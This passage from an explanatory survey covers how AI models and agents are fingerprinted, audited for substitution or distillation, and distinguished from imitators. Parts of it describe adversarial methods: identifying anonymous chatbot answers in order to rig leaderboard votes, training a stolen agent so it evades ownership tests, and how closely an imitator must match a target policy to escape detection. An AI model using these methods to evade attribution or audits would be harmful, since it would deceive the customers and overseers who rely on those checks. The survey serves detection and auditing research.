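| 7 | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The average of the claimed model's and Service B's distributions is 50%, 25% and 25%. The KL divergence from that average is 0.48 bits for the claimed model and 0.31 bits for Service B, and the mean of the two, 0.40 bits, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For Service A it is 0.01 bits. Bruckner averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all the combinations and accepts the service's claim if the average falls below a threshold.

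The KL divergence of Service B from the claimed model would be infinite, which is too harsh a penalty with so little data. A model with a 2% chance of answering 5 will give no 5s in 30 tries more than half the time.

The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, which is mostly sampling noise, and 0.463 between answers from two different models. The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one. An audit with 16 combinations takes 240 one-word answers, costs a few cents at most and has an error rate of 9.5%.

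These error rates are probably too low, because both halves of each model's answers came from the same period and the same mix of providers. When the reference answers came from a different provider, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, including OpenAI's o-series, because the method needs the model's immediate choice.

The distances also carry some information about families. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, 59.5% of the assignments were correct, compared with 18.4% for guessing.

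Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was surprisingly close to a Qwen model whose weights anyone can download. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of a single model's answers. A search through all pairs will turn up some accidental matches, as Hyatt warned about chess engines. At the threshold that gives a 7.3% error rate, about 990 of the 13,530 pairs of different models would be wrongly matched. Palmyra and the Qwen model are much closer than the typical pair, so a close relationship is more likely than coincidence, but the distance can't show that their weights are identical. Bruckner presents the match as a statistical finding and makes no accusation.

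### Eight chosen questions

An investigator can also choose questions that reveal differences between models. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers in much the same way in any application. The answers need to be consistent because most chat services add a system prompt, hidden instructions that come before the user's question and can change the model's tone, role and even name.

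The researchers started with about 50 questions and used a search to find eight that worked well together. Useful questions included ones that asked who created the model, asked when its training data ends, requested something harmful, posed an ethical question or mixed several languages in one sentence. Harmful requests work because each model tends to refuse in its own words, whatever its system prompt.

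A model's answers can help identify it even when they are false. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini wrongly gave its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so the mistake helps to tell the two models apart. Pasquini and colleagues think such errors usually arise because developers trained one model on another's output.

LLMmap turns each of eight question-answer pairs into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the lists to choose among 42 model versions. The network was trained on 75 simulated applications per model, with varied system prompts and settings. Some applications added retrieved documents or told the model to reason step by step. None of the system prompts or settings in the test applications had appeared in training.

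LLMmap identified the right model version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and 90% with three. Its accuracy was lowest on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with closely related ones such as Smaug, a version of Llama 3 70B that another company had trained further.

A second form of LLMmap produces a vector for each model, as the chess network does for each player, so investigators can add a new model by storing its vector. It identified models correctly 91% of the time when it had trained on them and 81% when it had not. Another classifier, which decides whether a model is in the database, was right about 82% of the time. All 42 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues found that text-based methods do worse inside coding harnesses.

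### Program code

Code leaves a model fewer stylistic choices than conversation does, but models still differ in how they name variables, lay out functions and write comments. For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) had eight models write 4,000 C programs each. They trained a classifier on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. With five candidate models, it identified the right one 95.4% of the time. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two closely related OpenAI models, 97.6% of the time.

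This is far better than the F1 of 0.589 that Ghaleb got from the new code alone in GitHub pull requests, but the conditions were much easier. Each model wrote complete programs from the same list of tasks, whereas a pull request often changes a few lines in a project whose style is already set. The 4,000 tasks also came from only 300 templates, such as sorting an array of a given size, or about 13 tasks per template. If tasks from one template appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier could have learned how each model usually solves that exercise.

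The differences between models may also shrink, because they train on largely the same public code. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), which extends attribution to JavaScript, warns that if models' coding styles converge, even a model's family may become hard to identify.

### Anonymous answers on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer before the site reveals their names. Anyone who can recognise a model from its answer can vote for it every time.

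*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that identifying a model from its answers takes little skill. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time, but it rarely revealed the version, and the leaderboard discards votes when a model gives its name. So the researchers sent the same question to 22 models 50 times each and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared in the answers. It separated one model's answers from the others' with 92% to 96% accuracy on ordinary English questions, and it did better on mathematics and in some other languages. Using only the length of the answer gave about 70% accuracy.

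The 95% figure comes from tests in which the target model gave half the answers. On a leaderboard with 100 equally likely models, it would give only one answer in 100. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer would flag the target 0.95 times per 100 answers and other models 4.95 times, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. If the attacker could ask a second question and the detector's errors on the two questions were independent, a model flagged both times would be the target 78% of the time.

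The researchers simulated the attack on past votes, assuming 95% accuracy. Moving Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took about 700 votes but about 45,000 questions, because the attacker had to wait for the model to appear. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took about 3,100 votes and 206,000 questions. The attacker must be able to recognise the model. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), two strategies had no effect when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the contests. The site's operators, who worked with Huang and colleagues on defences such as logins, said they knew of no real attempts.

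Researchers have used the same weakness to study the leaderboard itself, where companies can test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes asking these models who they were and who trained them. The answers linked 64 private models to 10 companies, while another 14 remained unidentified. The researchers needed only the company's name, so the vagueness of the answers did little harm.

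Anonymous models also appear on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. According to 凤凰网's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), three from between February and April 2026 turned out to be early versions of models from Zhipu, Xiaomi and Ant Group. In August another, Ox Alpha, attracted developers with free access, but Constantin's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026) reported that its unnamed provider kept every prompt.

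An independent tester, Ben Davis, said he was "99% certain" that Ox Alpha belonged to Zhipu's GLM-5 series. 李 describes the evidence in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude*. Ox Alpha's input token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's for each of 25 different prompts, which suggests that both split text the same way and that Ox Alpha had a fixed hidden instruction. The counts for four test videos exactly matched those of another GLM model. Zhipu had not confirmed the connection by 24 August.

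Token counts are billing information, so this evidence comes from the software around the model, not from the model's decisions. It was more precise than judgements of style. 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* reported that when Union Alpha appeared in September, one user thought it wrote like GPT and others took it for a GLM model.

### Testing whether two services give the same answers

A customer who pays for a particular model doesn't need to identify it among many candidates. The question is whether the service draws its answers from the same distribution as a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares how alike answers are within each source with how alike they are between sources:

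MMD = (average similarity of two answers from P) + (average similarity of two answers from Q) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each).

For one-word answers, similarity can be 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. In the earlier example, two answers from the claimed model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two answers from Service B match with probability 0.38. One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.62. For Service A, the MMD is 0.02.

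To check whether an MMD value could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a value as large as the original, the auditor rejects the claim that the two sources are the same. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same exact-match statistic to the tools an agent chooses, so it tests decisions without using any text.

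Exact matching fails for longer answers. Two 50-token answers from the same model are almost never identical, so all three averages would be close to zero whichever models they came from. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. By this measure, "The museum opened in 1921" and "The museum closed in 1934" agree in three places out of five if each word is one token.

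The researchers tried the test on services they had altered themselves, for example by compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. With 250 answers from each source, 10 to each of 25 prompts, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the alterations at a 5% false-alarm rate. Outright swaps of one model for another were easier to catch. Even when the researchers compared characters, which weakens the test, it caught every swap except those between versions of Llama, of which it caught about three in four.

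In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints offering four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. They allowed for two common levels of numerical precision and still found that 11 endpoints gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers were less varied than the original's, which a different sampling setting could cause, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. He did the work at Stanford, and the team released its software and data so others can check the result.

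Bruckner's data from 2026 suggest that providers still differ. In 10 of 34 comparisons of one model at two providers, the two providers' answers were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. A typical pair of different models is 0.463 apart, so Bruckner overstates the result in writing that these providers differ more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, and the most extreme case, a small Llama model at two providers, was 0.716 apart.

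### Paid services that swap models

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well customers could detect a swapped model from the outside. A provider can cut costs by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. The researchers trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantised versions. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Earlier work with the same method had separated unrelated models 98% of the time and larger models from smaller ones in the same series about 80% of the time.

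Asking a model its name doesn't help identify it. A quantised model gives the same name as the original, and a provider can supply a false one. When Cai and colleagues gave three other models a system prompt that began "You are LLaMA", the models usually gave answers consistent with the prompt, though some occasionally contradicted it.

A provider could also send most requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheap one. If a share s of requests goes to the cheap model, the MMD between the service and the genuine model is s² times its value under full substitution. With 20% of requests diverted, the MMD is only 4% as large, and an auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with large Llama models, the MMD test detected a 20% diversion no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate.

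They also found that the test caught fewer than 20% of quantised versions of smaller models, even when every answer came from the quantised version. Gao and colleagues got much better results with the same statistic and similar prompts, so it is unclear how reliably the test detects quantisation.

An auditor who has answers from the likely substitute can estimate what share of requests the provider diverts. In the earlier example, the claimed model never answers 5, and Service B does so half the time. If a service mixes the two and gives that answer 10% of the time, it is sending about 20% of requests to the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats full substitution and mixed routing as separate problems, and it estimates the diverted share in mixed routing in a similar way, using likelihoods.

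Some services return the probability of each token, which is much stronger evidence than the text. Quantisation shifts these probabilities slightly even when it doesn't change the words. But the probabilities also vary a little with hardware and software, the provider can withhold them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that takes only text from the service. The auditor generates about 100 answers with a local copy of the model and uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank.

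A particular worry is unofficial resellers, which researchers use when the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 widely used resellers against the official services and found frequent failures in tests of usefulness and safety. It distinguishes inconsistent behaviour from substitution of a different model, since a reseller can give unreliable answers while still using the advertised model.

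A provider that wanted to prove its honesty could run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the method only works if the provider agrees to use it.

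### Family, version, endpoint and weights

Wang and colleagues, who built LIDAR for coding agents, note that evidence about a family, a version, an endpoint or the routing of a single request does not prove a claim about the other three. The methods in this section support different claims and fail in different ways.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What can mislead the investigator |
|---|---|---|
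| Same family | The model's own account of its name, or its nearest neighbour in single-word answers | A false name in the system prompt, or heavy further training |
| Same version | A classifier with references for every candidate, such as LLMmap | A relative that another company has trained further |
| Same endpoint | An equality test against earlier answers from that endpoint | Updates, or a change in how the service routes requests |
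| Same weights | A certificate from protected hardware | Two sets of weights that behave almost identically |

System prompts mostly complicate claims about which model an endpoint runs. Two services can run identical weights and give quite different answers because one has told the model to be brief. An equality test would correctly detect a difference, but a customer could wrongly conclude that the provider had swapped the model. LLMmap handles system prompts better because it trains on many of them, but that also makes it unsuitable for detecting when a service has changed its system prompt.

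Quantisation changes every weight in a model but leaves most of its answers the same, so a classifier can label a quantised model as the same version as the original, and an equality test sometimes can't tell their endpoints apart. Whether the quantised model counts as the advertised one depends on what the provider promised.

An endpoint that routes requests may not have a single identity. OpenRouter sent requests for 31 of Bruckner's models to two or more providers that returned enough answers to compare, so answers collected over an hour could come from several deployments. If they do, an audit describes the mixture and can't establish which model wrote any particular answer.

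Further training can hide a model's origin. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found its single-word answers closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for such cases in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. They pick random pairs of tokens and use the original model's weights to search for prompts that make that model slightly prefer one token of each pair as the start of its answer. A model derived from the original should keep most of these slight preferences, while there is no reason to expect them in an unrelated model.

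They tried this on five original models and 693 versions that others had trained further or quantised. The test recognised most of the derived models with almost no false matches, and those it missed tended to have lost much of their general ability. It needs the original model's weights but only text from the suspect model. A match shows that the suspect model descends from those weights and isn't merely similar, though the two may not be identical.

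## Recognising a copied or distilled policy

Someone who steals a model's weights can run an exact copy, or train the copy further to change its behaviour slightly. Someone who can only watch the model work can distil it by training a new model on its answers or traces. The distilled model has its own weights, so a test of descent like the one Hu and colleagues built for language models may not detect the link. An investigator would then have to rely on whatever habits the new model picked up from the original.

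Researchers have studied copying in reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. These agents are often small enough that a researcher can train dozens of them and know which are copies. That is rarely possible with large language models.

### Probe states

Two neural networks with very different weights can behave the same, so comparing weights is a poor way to compare policies. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) described a policy by its actions in a few chosen situations, called probe states. In one test task, Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They fed 20 probe states to each policy and recorded the probability it gave to each push. The resulting fingerprint had 40 numbers, however large the policy's network was.

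Suppose there were only three probe states, with the pole leaning left, standing upright and leaning right. The original policy pushes left with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and an exact copy gives the same three numbers. An independent policy might give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. It matches the original when the pole leans because any competent policy pushes the cart under a falling pole. Only the upright state distinguishes the independent policy from the copy, so how informative a fingerprint is depends on its probe states.

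Harb and colleagues trained a network to predict a policy's score from its fingerprint, without running the policy. The training data were the fingerprints and scores of randomly generated policies. The probe states began as random noise, and training adjusted them along with the network's weights. The researchers then altered new policies step by step to raise the predicted score. No policy in the training data had averaged more than 30 points out of 100, yet the altered policies became nearly optimal. The method failed when the network received the weights of a multi-layer policy instead of the policy's fingerprint.

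Forty numbers evidently captured most of what determined a policy's score. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, used the same technique to give one network information about what another had learned, and cite earlier work in which a few probe states were enough for learning complex movement. But probe states that predict scores well may not distinguish a copy from an equally good independent policy. An owner needs states in which the copy behaves like the original and independent policies don't, which is also what Dailey needed from his chess positions.

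### Ownership tests based on shared mistakes

Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, looked for such situations among an agent's mistakes. Their agents played the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man from the screen image. The researchers searched for masks, which are fixed patterns of small changes to the image that make the original agent choose a wrong action in almost any frame. They trained five other agents with the same network design and algorithm, and searched for masks that would not mislead these agents in the same way. Each candidate mask received a score:

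score = fooling rate × (1 − agreement).

The fooling rate is the share of frames in which the mask changes the original's action. Agreement is the share of masked frames in which an independent agent chooses the same action as the original. A mask that fools the original in 90% of frames, with 20% agreement, scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The published formula uses the independent agent that agrees least with the original, which is lenient because a mask that misled the other four in the same way as the original could still score well.

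To test a suspect, a verifier lets it play normally and adds one mask for 40 consecutive frames, starting at a random moment. The original agent receives the same masked frames. If the two choose the same action in at least half of them, the verifier records a vote of "stolen" for that mask. The verifier does this for ten masks and goes by the majority.

Exact copies agreed with the original almost 100% of the time. Tekgul and Asokan compared each of six originals with 15 independent agents. The majority vote across masks never labelled an independent agent as stolen, although one or two individual masks occasionally did. With no false matches in 90 comparisons, the true false-match rate could still be about 3%. In 30 of the comparisons, the independent agent shared the original's algorithm and had also been used to design the masks, so the study did not test the masks on new agents of the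 kind most likely to be confused with the original.

Tekgul and Asokan then trained some of the stolen copies for another 200 games. In others, they removed half the network's connections before the extra training. The table shows how many of the ten masks still gave a "stolen" vote and how much performance the copy lost, on a scale where 100% means playing as badly as possible. A2C, DQN and PPO are training algorithms.

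| Agent | Votes after further training | Performance lost | Votes after removing half the connections | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 10 | 0% | 9 | 0% |
| Pong, DQN | 9 | 0% | 7 | 80% |
| Pong, PPO | 9 | 0% | 7 | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 6 | 0% | 7 | 3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 2 | 87% | 0 | 74% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 3 | 51% | 3 | 57% |

Four of the six copies kept their skill after further training, and the test recognised all four. It missed the other two, which had become much worse players. Tekgul and Asokan count this in the test's favour because a thief gains little from a ruined copy. The A2C copy for Ms. Pac-Man is more worrying for an owner, because its average agreement with the original fell from 0.82 after 50 extra games to 0.75 after 100 and 0.62 after 200, with no loss of skill. With more training, it might well have avoided detection.

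When the copied Pong agents were retrained, they kept the original's mistakes longer than its ordinary habits. Even in frames where the copies normally chose a different action from the original, a mask that misled the original led them to make the same mistake 87% to 94% of the time.

A thief who understands the method can remove the evidence by training the copy to ignore small changes to the image. In Pong, this reduced the votes from ten to zero without reducing the copy's performance. When the owner trained the original the same way before designing the masks, they again recognised the copy in Pong.

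The method can also help a dishonest accuser. Tekgul and Asokan designed masks for one agent without checking them against others, then used them to accuse unrelated agents of being copies. This mostly failed, but for PPO agents in Pong, an average of six in ten masks identified independent agents as stolen. Separately trained agents can therefore have the same weaknesses. A judge can guard against false claims by training more independent agents and rejecting any claim whose masks also identify those agents as stolen.

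*RAFP* (2025) describes similar safeguards for language models. The developer finds strange prompts to which a model gives a characteristic answer, and publishes a cryptographic hash of each prompt and answer before releasing the model. This fixes the evidence in advance without revealing it. In a dispute, the developer reveals one of the prompts and checks that unrelated models do not give the same answer.

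Separate agents can look alike because their developers used the same training settings. *HyperInfer*, the method in *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), infers an agent's training settings from its actions, with over 90% accuracy in cases such as PPO on Cart Pole. Two agents could therefore share a recognisable habit because both developers kept the same defaults.

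Masks have two further limits. First, the verifier has to control what the suspect sees, but someone investigating a robot may have only video of its movements. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) addresses this problem by deliberately marking the robot's behaviour. Second, every copy in the *FLARE* experiments began with the original's weights. Tekgul and Asokan also tried to build copies by imitation, but none played well, so they could not find out whether a distilled agent would make the same mistakes as the original.

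### Auditing the data behind an agent

Distillation uses the original's traces as training data, so an owner could test whether a suspect learned from those traces. *ORL-AUDITOR* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides such a test for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded traces.

The auditor trains about 15 "shadow" agents on the owner's dataset, each from a different random starting point, to show how much agents can vary when they learn from the same data. The auditor then takes one trace from the dataset and records the action that each shadow agent and the suspect would take in each situation. A separate network called a critic estimates the total future reward that would follow each action, which turns each agent's actions into a series of numbers. The auditor then measures how far each series lies from the shadow agents' average.

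Suppose the shadow agents' distances from the average have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A suspect at 0.11 is within their typical range, so the auditor concludes that it trained on the trace, whereas a suspect at 0.25 is an outlier and the auditor concludes that it did not.

Du and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs and controlling a four-legged robot. For each task they recorded five separately trained agents to make five datasets, then trained 30 offline agents on each dataset. With their preferred measure of distance, the test recognised 95% to 99.9% of the agents that had used a dataset, depending on the task and training method. In 11 of the 12 combinations of task and method, it wrongly matched fewer than 5% of the agents that had not used the dataset. In the twelfth it wrongly matched 11.7%, well above the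 2.88% ceiling given in the paper's abstract. The agents in that combination had learned the walking task badly, so their behaviour revealed little about their data.

The errors point to a weakness in the test's design, which assumes that the suspect used the data unless its behaviour stands out. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the suspect, and asking for more certainty makes this worse. When Du and colleagues lowered the significance level from 1% to 0.1%, the range of behaviour that counted as a match widened. In the difficult walking case, the share of innocent agents that the test cleared fell by more than ten percentage points. An owner who wants to accuse someone would need the opposite rule, which treats the suspect as innocent unless its behaviour is too close to the shadow agents' to be a coincidence.

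The test also worked on public datasets from Google and DeepMind for a simulated running robot, but the datasets were easy to tell apart. Simple copies trained on three of them scored about 12,600, 4,200 and 0.

### A coding model and its teacher

The language model SWE-agent-LM-32B is a well-documented case of distillation with public traces. It began as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba's model for writing code, and was then trained on coding traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale compared 498 traces from this student with 284 from its teacher, using the ProcGrep procedures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was 0.25, about half the usual distance between two agents and the smallest of any pair in the study.

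The student was about three times as far from its teacher as an undefined baseline of roughly 0.08. If that baseline is the distance between two samples from one agent, the student and teacher were similar but far from identical. The student was one of the two easiest agents to identify. Its choices were more concentrated on a few procedures than the teacher's, with 0.41 bits less entropy. Distillation passed on some of the teacher's style but did not make the two hard to tell apart.

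Oderinwale also lists the pair of consecutive actions that most distinguishes each agent. For both teacher and student, that pair was creating a file and then running a test. Other agents share their most distinctive pair too, so what looks like an inherited habit may not be one.

| Most distinctive pair of actions | Agents, with how far they exceed the baseline rate |
|---|---|
| Create a file, then run a test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (9.7 times), SWE-agent-LM-32B (6.0 times) |
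| Create a file, then edit | Claude 3 Opus (4.7 times), GPT-4 (3.3 times) |
| Run a test, then edit | GPT-4o (3.3 times), Claude 3.5 (2.5 times) |

The lower two rows each pair an Anthropic model with an OpenAI model from roughly the same period. A shared distinctive habit is therefore weak evidence that one model learned from the other.

One pair also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The student and teacher both ran in the SWE-agent harness, and sharing a harness makes agents more alike, so a fair comparison is with other agents in that harness. There were six besides the student, including the teacher. If each were equally likely to be nearest to the student, the teacher would be nearest one time in six by chance. The small distance between student and teacher adds some evidence, but finding out how often unrelated models come that close would require measuring many more of them.

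The most useful missing control is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before training on Claude's traces. If the base model was already close to Claude 3.7 in the same harness, the traces explain little of the similarity. A second control would train the same base model on a different teacher's traces and check whether it moved towards that teacher instead. Repeating both controls with several students would show which behaviours a student takes from its teacher and which any model learns by practising software repair.

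### Common training data and good solutions

Two models may resemble each other because they learned from the same material. The audit by Du and colleagues works only because agents trained on one dataset behave alike, even though none of them copied another. Language models share a great deal of public text and code, some of which now comes from other language models. A developer's model might therefore pick up another model's habits even if the developer never sent that model a question. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini wrongly gave its name as GPT-4. It could have picked up the name in this way or from deliberate training on GPT-4's answers, and the wrong name alone isn't enough to tell which.

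Models may also converge on the same good solution. Du and colleagues found one spacecraft-landing trace that was much harder to link to its dataset than two others they examined. They suspect that it recorded a basic strategy, such as firing the thrusters all the way down, and that similar traces appeared in the other four datasets. Coding agents probably converge too, because reading a file before editing it is sensible whoever trained the model. Either explanation could account for Oderinwale's finding that models released at about the same time behaved alike.

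Mistakes help distinguish copying from convergence. If two models are alike only because they both found good solutions, the resemblance should mostly disappear when they fail. SWE-agent-LM-32B shared 20.4% of its teacher's tool patterns when it solved a task and 19.3% when it failed. These similar rates are modest evidence that the resemblance doesn't depend on finding the right answer. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedures may help a student succeed, but a gap of 1.1 percentage points is too small to show that.

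Shared training data is harder to rule out, because models can learn the same mistakes from the same source. An investigator can check whether one model resembles a particular version of the other, as with Shredder 13 and Stockfish, and whether the resemblance began only after that version's release. Even this evidence can mislead if many people posted that version's answers online and both developers collected them.

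### The dispute over distillation of American models

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They allege that DeepSeek used the material to train its R1 and V3 models and that Alibaba used it to improve Qwen.

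The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to unauthorised access and the scale of the copying. They describe requests sent through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and proxy services known as "transfer stations", as well as premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. They also allege that the companies switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them.

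China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a spokesperson who called the accusation groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

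The ministry's defence of distillation and the agencies' complaint about access are partly about different things, and each part of the accusation needs different evidence. Account and traffic records, unlike a trained model's behaviour, can show that someone sent millions of requests, when they sent them and which accounts paid. But resellers and proxies may hide the customer's identity, and the records can't show what the customer did with the answers. A company might have collected some of them to compare a rival's model with its own.

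Behaviour is more relevant to whether a company trained on another model's answers, but on its own it can only make this more or less likely. Suppose an investigator compares a Chinese model with six American models and finds that it behaves most like the one its developer allegedly queried. Assume that a distilled model is always closest to its teacher, and that an unrelated model is equally likely to be closest to any of the six. The finding then multiplies the odds of distillation by six, which would raise a probability of 10% to 40%. Shared training data would weaken this evidence by making some American models more likely than others to be closest to any new model.

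Failing to find a resemblance wouldn't clear the company either. The agencies allege that the companies tried to take the best capabilities of each American model, and a student with four teachers might not closely resemble any of them. Some traces of a teacher also disappear in training. According to *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026), students tend to smooth out slight shifts in a teacher's probabilities as if they were noise.

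A model's behaviour can't confirm the agencies' claim that distillation was the "core" of a company's strategy, because that depends on how well the model would have performed without distillation. Internal training records, or a second model trained without the disputed data, would be far better evidence.

An American developer could learn much more from a suspect model's behaviour by combining it with its own records of the answers that suspicious accounts received. If those accounts asked mostly about mathematics, a model trained on the answers should resemble the developer's model more closely in mathematics than in subjects the accounts never asked about. Shared training data gives no reason to expect that pattern. The developer could also compute the probability its own model assigns to the suspect's answers in each subject, which outsiders can't do for a closed model. Or it could plant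 marks in the answers it sends to accounts it distrusts.

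## Hiding one's habits and imitating another agent

Most of the tests so far involved agents that made no effort to avoid recognition. An agent that does try may hide its habits or imitate another agent. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), which covers disguised writing, defines obfuscation, or hiding, as any attempt to fool a stylometric classifier. Imitation is the narrower case in which the writer tries to make the classifier name a particular other author.

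Suppose Ana opens a second account and doesn't want anyone to recognise it. In the middlegame position from the earlier example, she normally plays the bishop move 60% of the time, the pawn push 30% and the knight retreat 10%. Boris plays them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. On the new account, Ana pushes the pawn 80% of the time and plays each of the other moves 10% of the time. Over 20 such positions she pushes the pawn about 16 times, whereas she or Boris would normally push it about six times. The account looks like neither player's, so Ana has hidden her habits without imitating Boris.

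An onlooker who had to choose between Ana and Boris would still confidently name Boris. The pawn pushes are no evidence either way, but the few knight retreats count slightly more for Boris than the few bishop moves do for Ana. On average, each position adds 0.05 nats of evidence for Boris, so the odds in his favour reach 1,000 to 1 after about 135 positions. However, anyone who compared the account with Boris's own games would reject the match.

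Ana can hide by moving away from her own policy in any direction, but to imitate Boris she has to match his policy in every kind of situation that an observer might check. A perfect imitation would also hide her.

### The limit on detection

Suppose an observer has a trace of n decisions and thinks it equally likely that Boris or an imitator made them. The observer knows both policies exactly. The best strategy is to name whichever candidate makes the trace more probable. If P and Q are the probabilities of a trace under the two policies, the chance of being right is

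accuracy = ½ Σ max[P(trace), Q(trace)], summed over all possible traces.

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Since P and Q each add up to 1 over all traces,

accuracy = ½ (1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ |P(trace) − Q(trace)|.

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the policies are identical and 1 when they can never produce the same trace. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence of the whole trace is n times the average per decision, d, so

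accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + √(n × d / 2)).

Two engines that match a reference engine in 60% and 55% of positions differ by about 0.005 nats per position. At that rate, no test can be right more than about 58% of the time after 10 decisions, or 75% after 100. The last column of the table estimates how often the best test would be right if the evidence came in many small, independent pieces.

| Decisions | Upper limit on accuracy | Approximate accuracy of the best test |
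|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 56% |
| 100 | 75% | 69% |
| 400 | 100% (no limit) | 84% |
| 1,000 | 100% (no limit) | 94% |
| 2,000 | 100% (no limit) | 99% |

The limit applies to any method, however much computing power it uses. An observer who has to estimate the policies from reference traces will do worse. But the formula assumes even prior odds and exactly two candidates, and it covers only evidence from the decisions. It also assumes that 0.005 nats is the right average for the situations in the trace.

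An imitation that is good enough over a short record may fail over a long one, because small differences from the target add up. To be sure that no test exceeds 75% accuracy, an imitator needs n × d to be at most 0.5, where n is the number of decisions and d is the difference per decision in nats. Over 100 decisions, that allows a difference of 0.005 nats per decision. Over 10,000 chess moves, or about 250 games, it allows only 0.00005.

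Unusual situations also favour the observer. Suppose an imitator's policy is identical to the original's in 99 situations out of 100 and differs by 0.5 nats in the other one. The average difference is again 0.005 nats, so an observer watching ordinary play needs about 1,380 decisions to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, while one who can create the revealing situation needs about 14. LIDAR's task with a misleading test is a probe of this kind. An imitator that learned from ordinary traces will have seen few rare situations, so its errors are likely to be largest there.

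### Disguised writing

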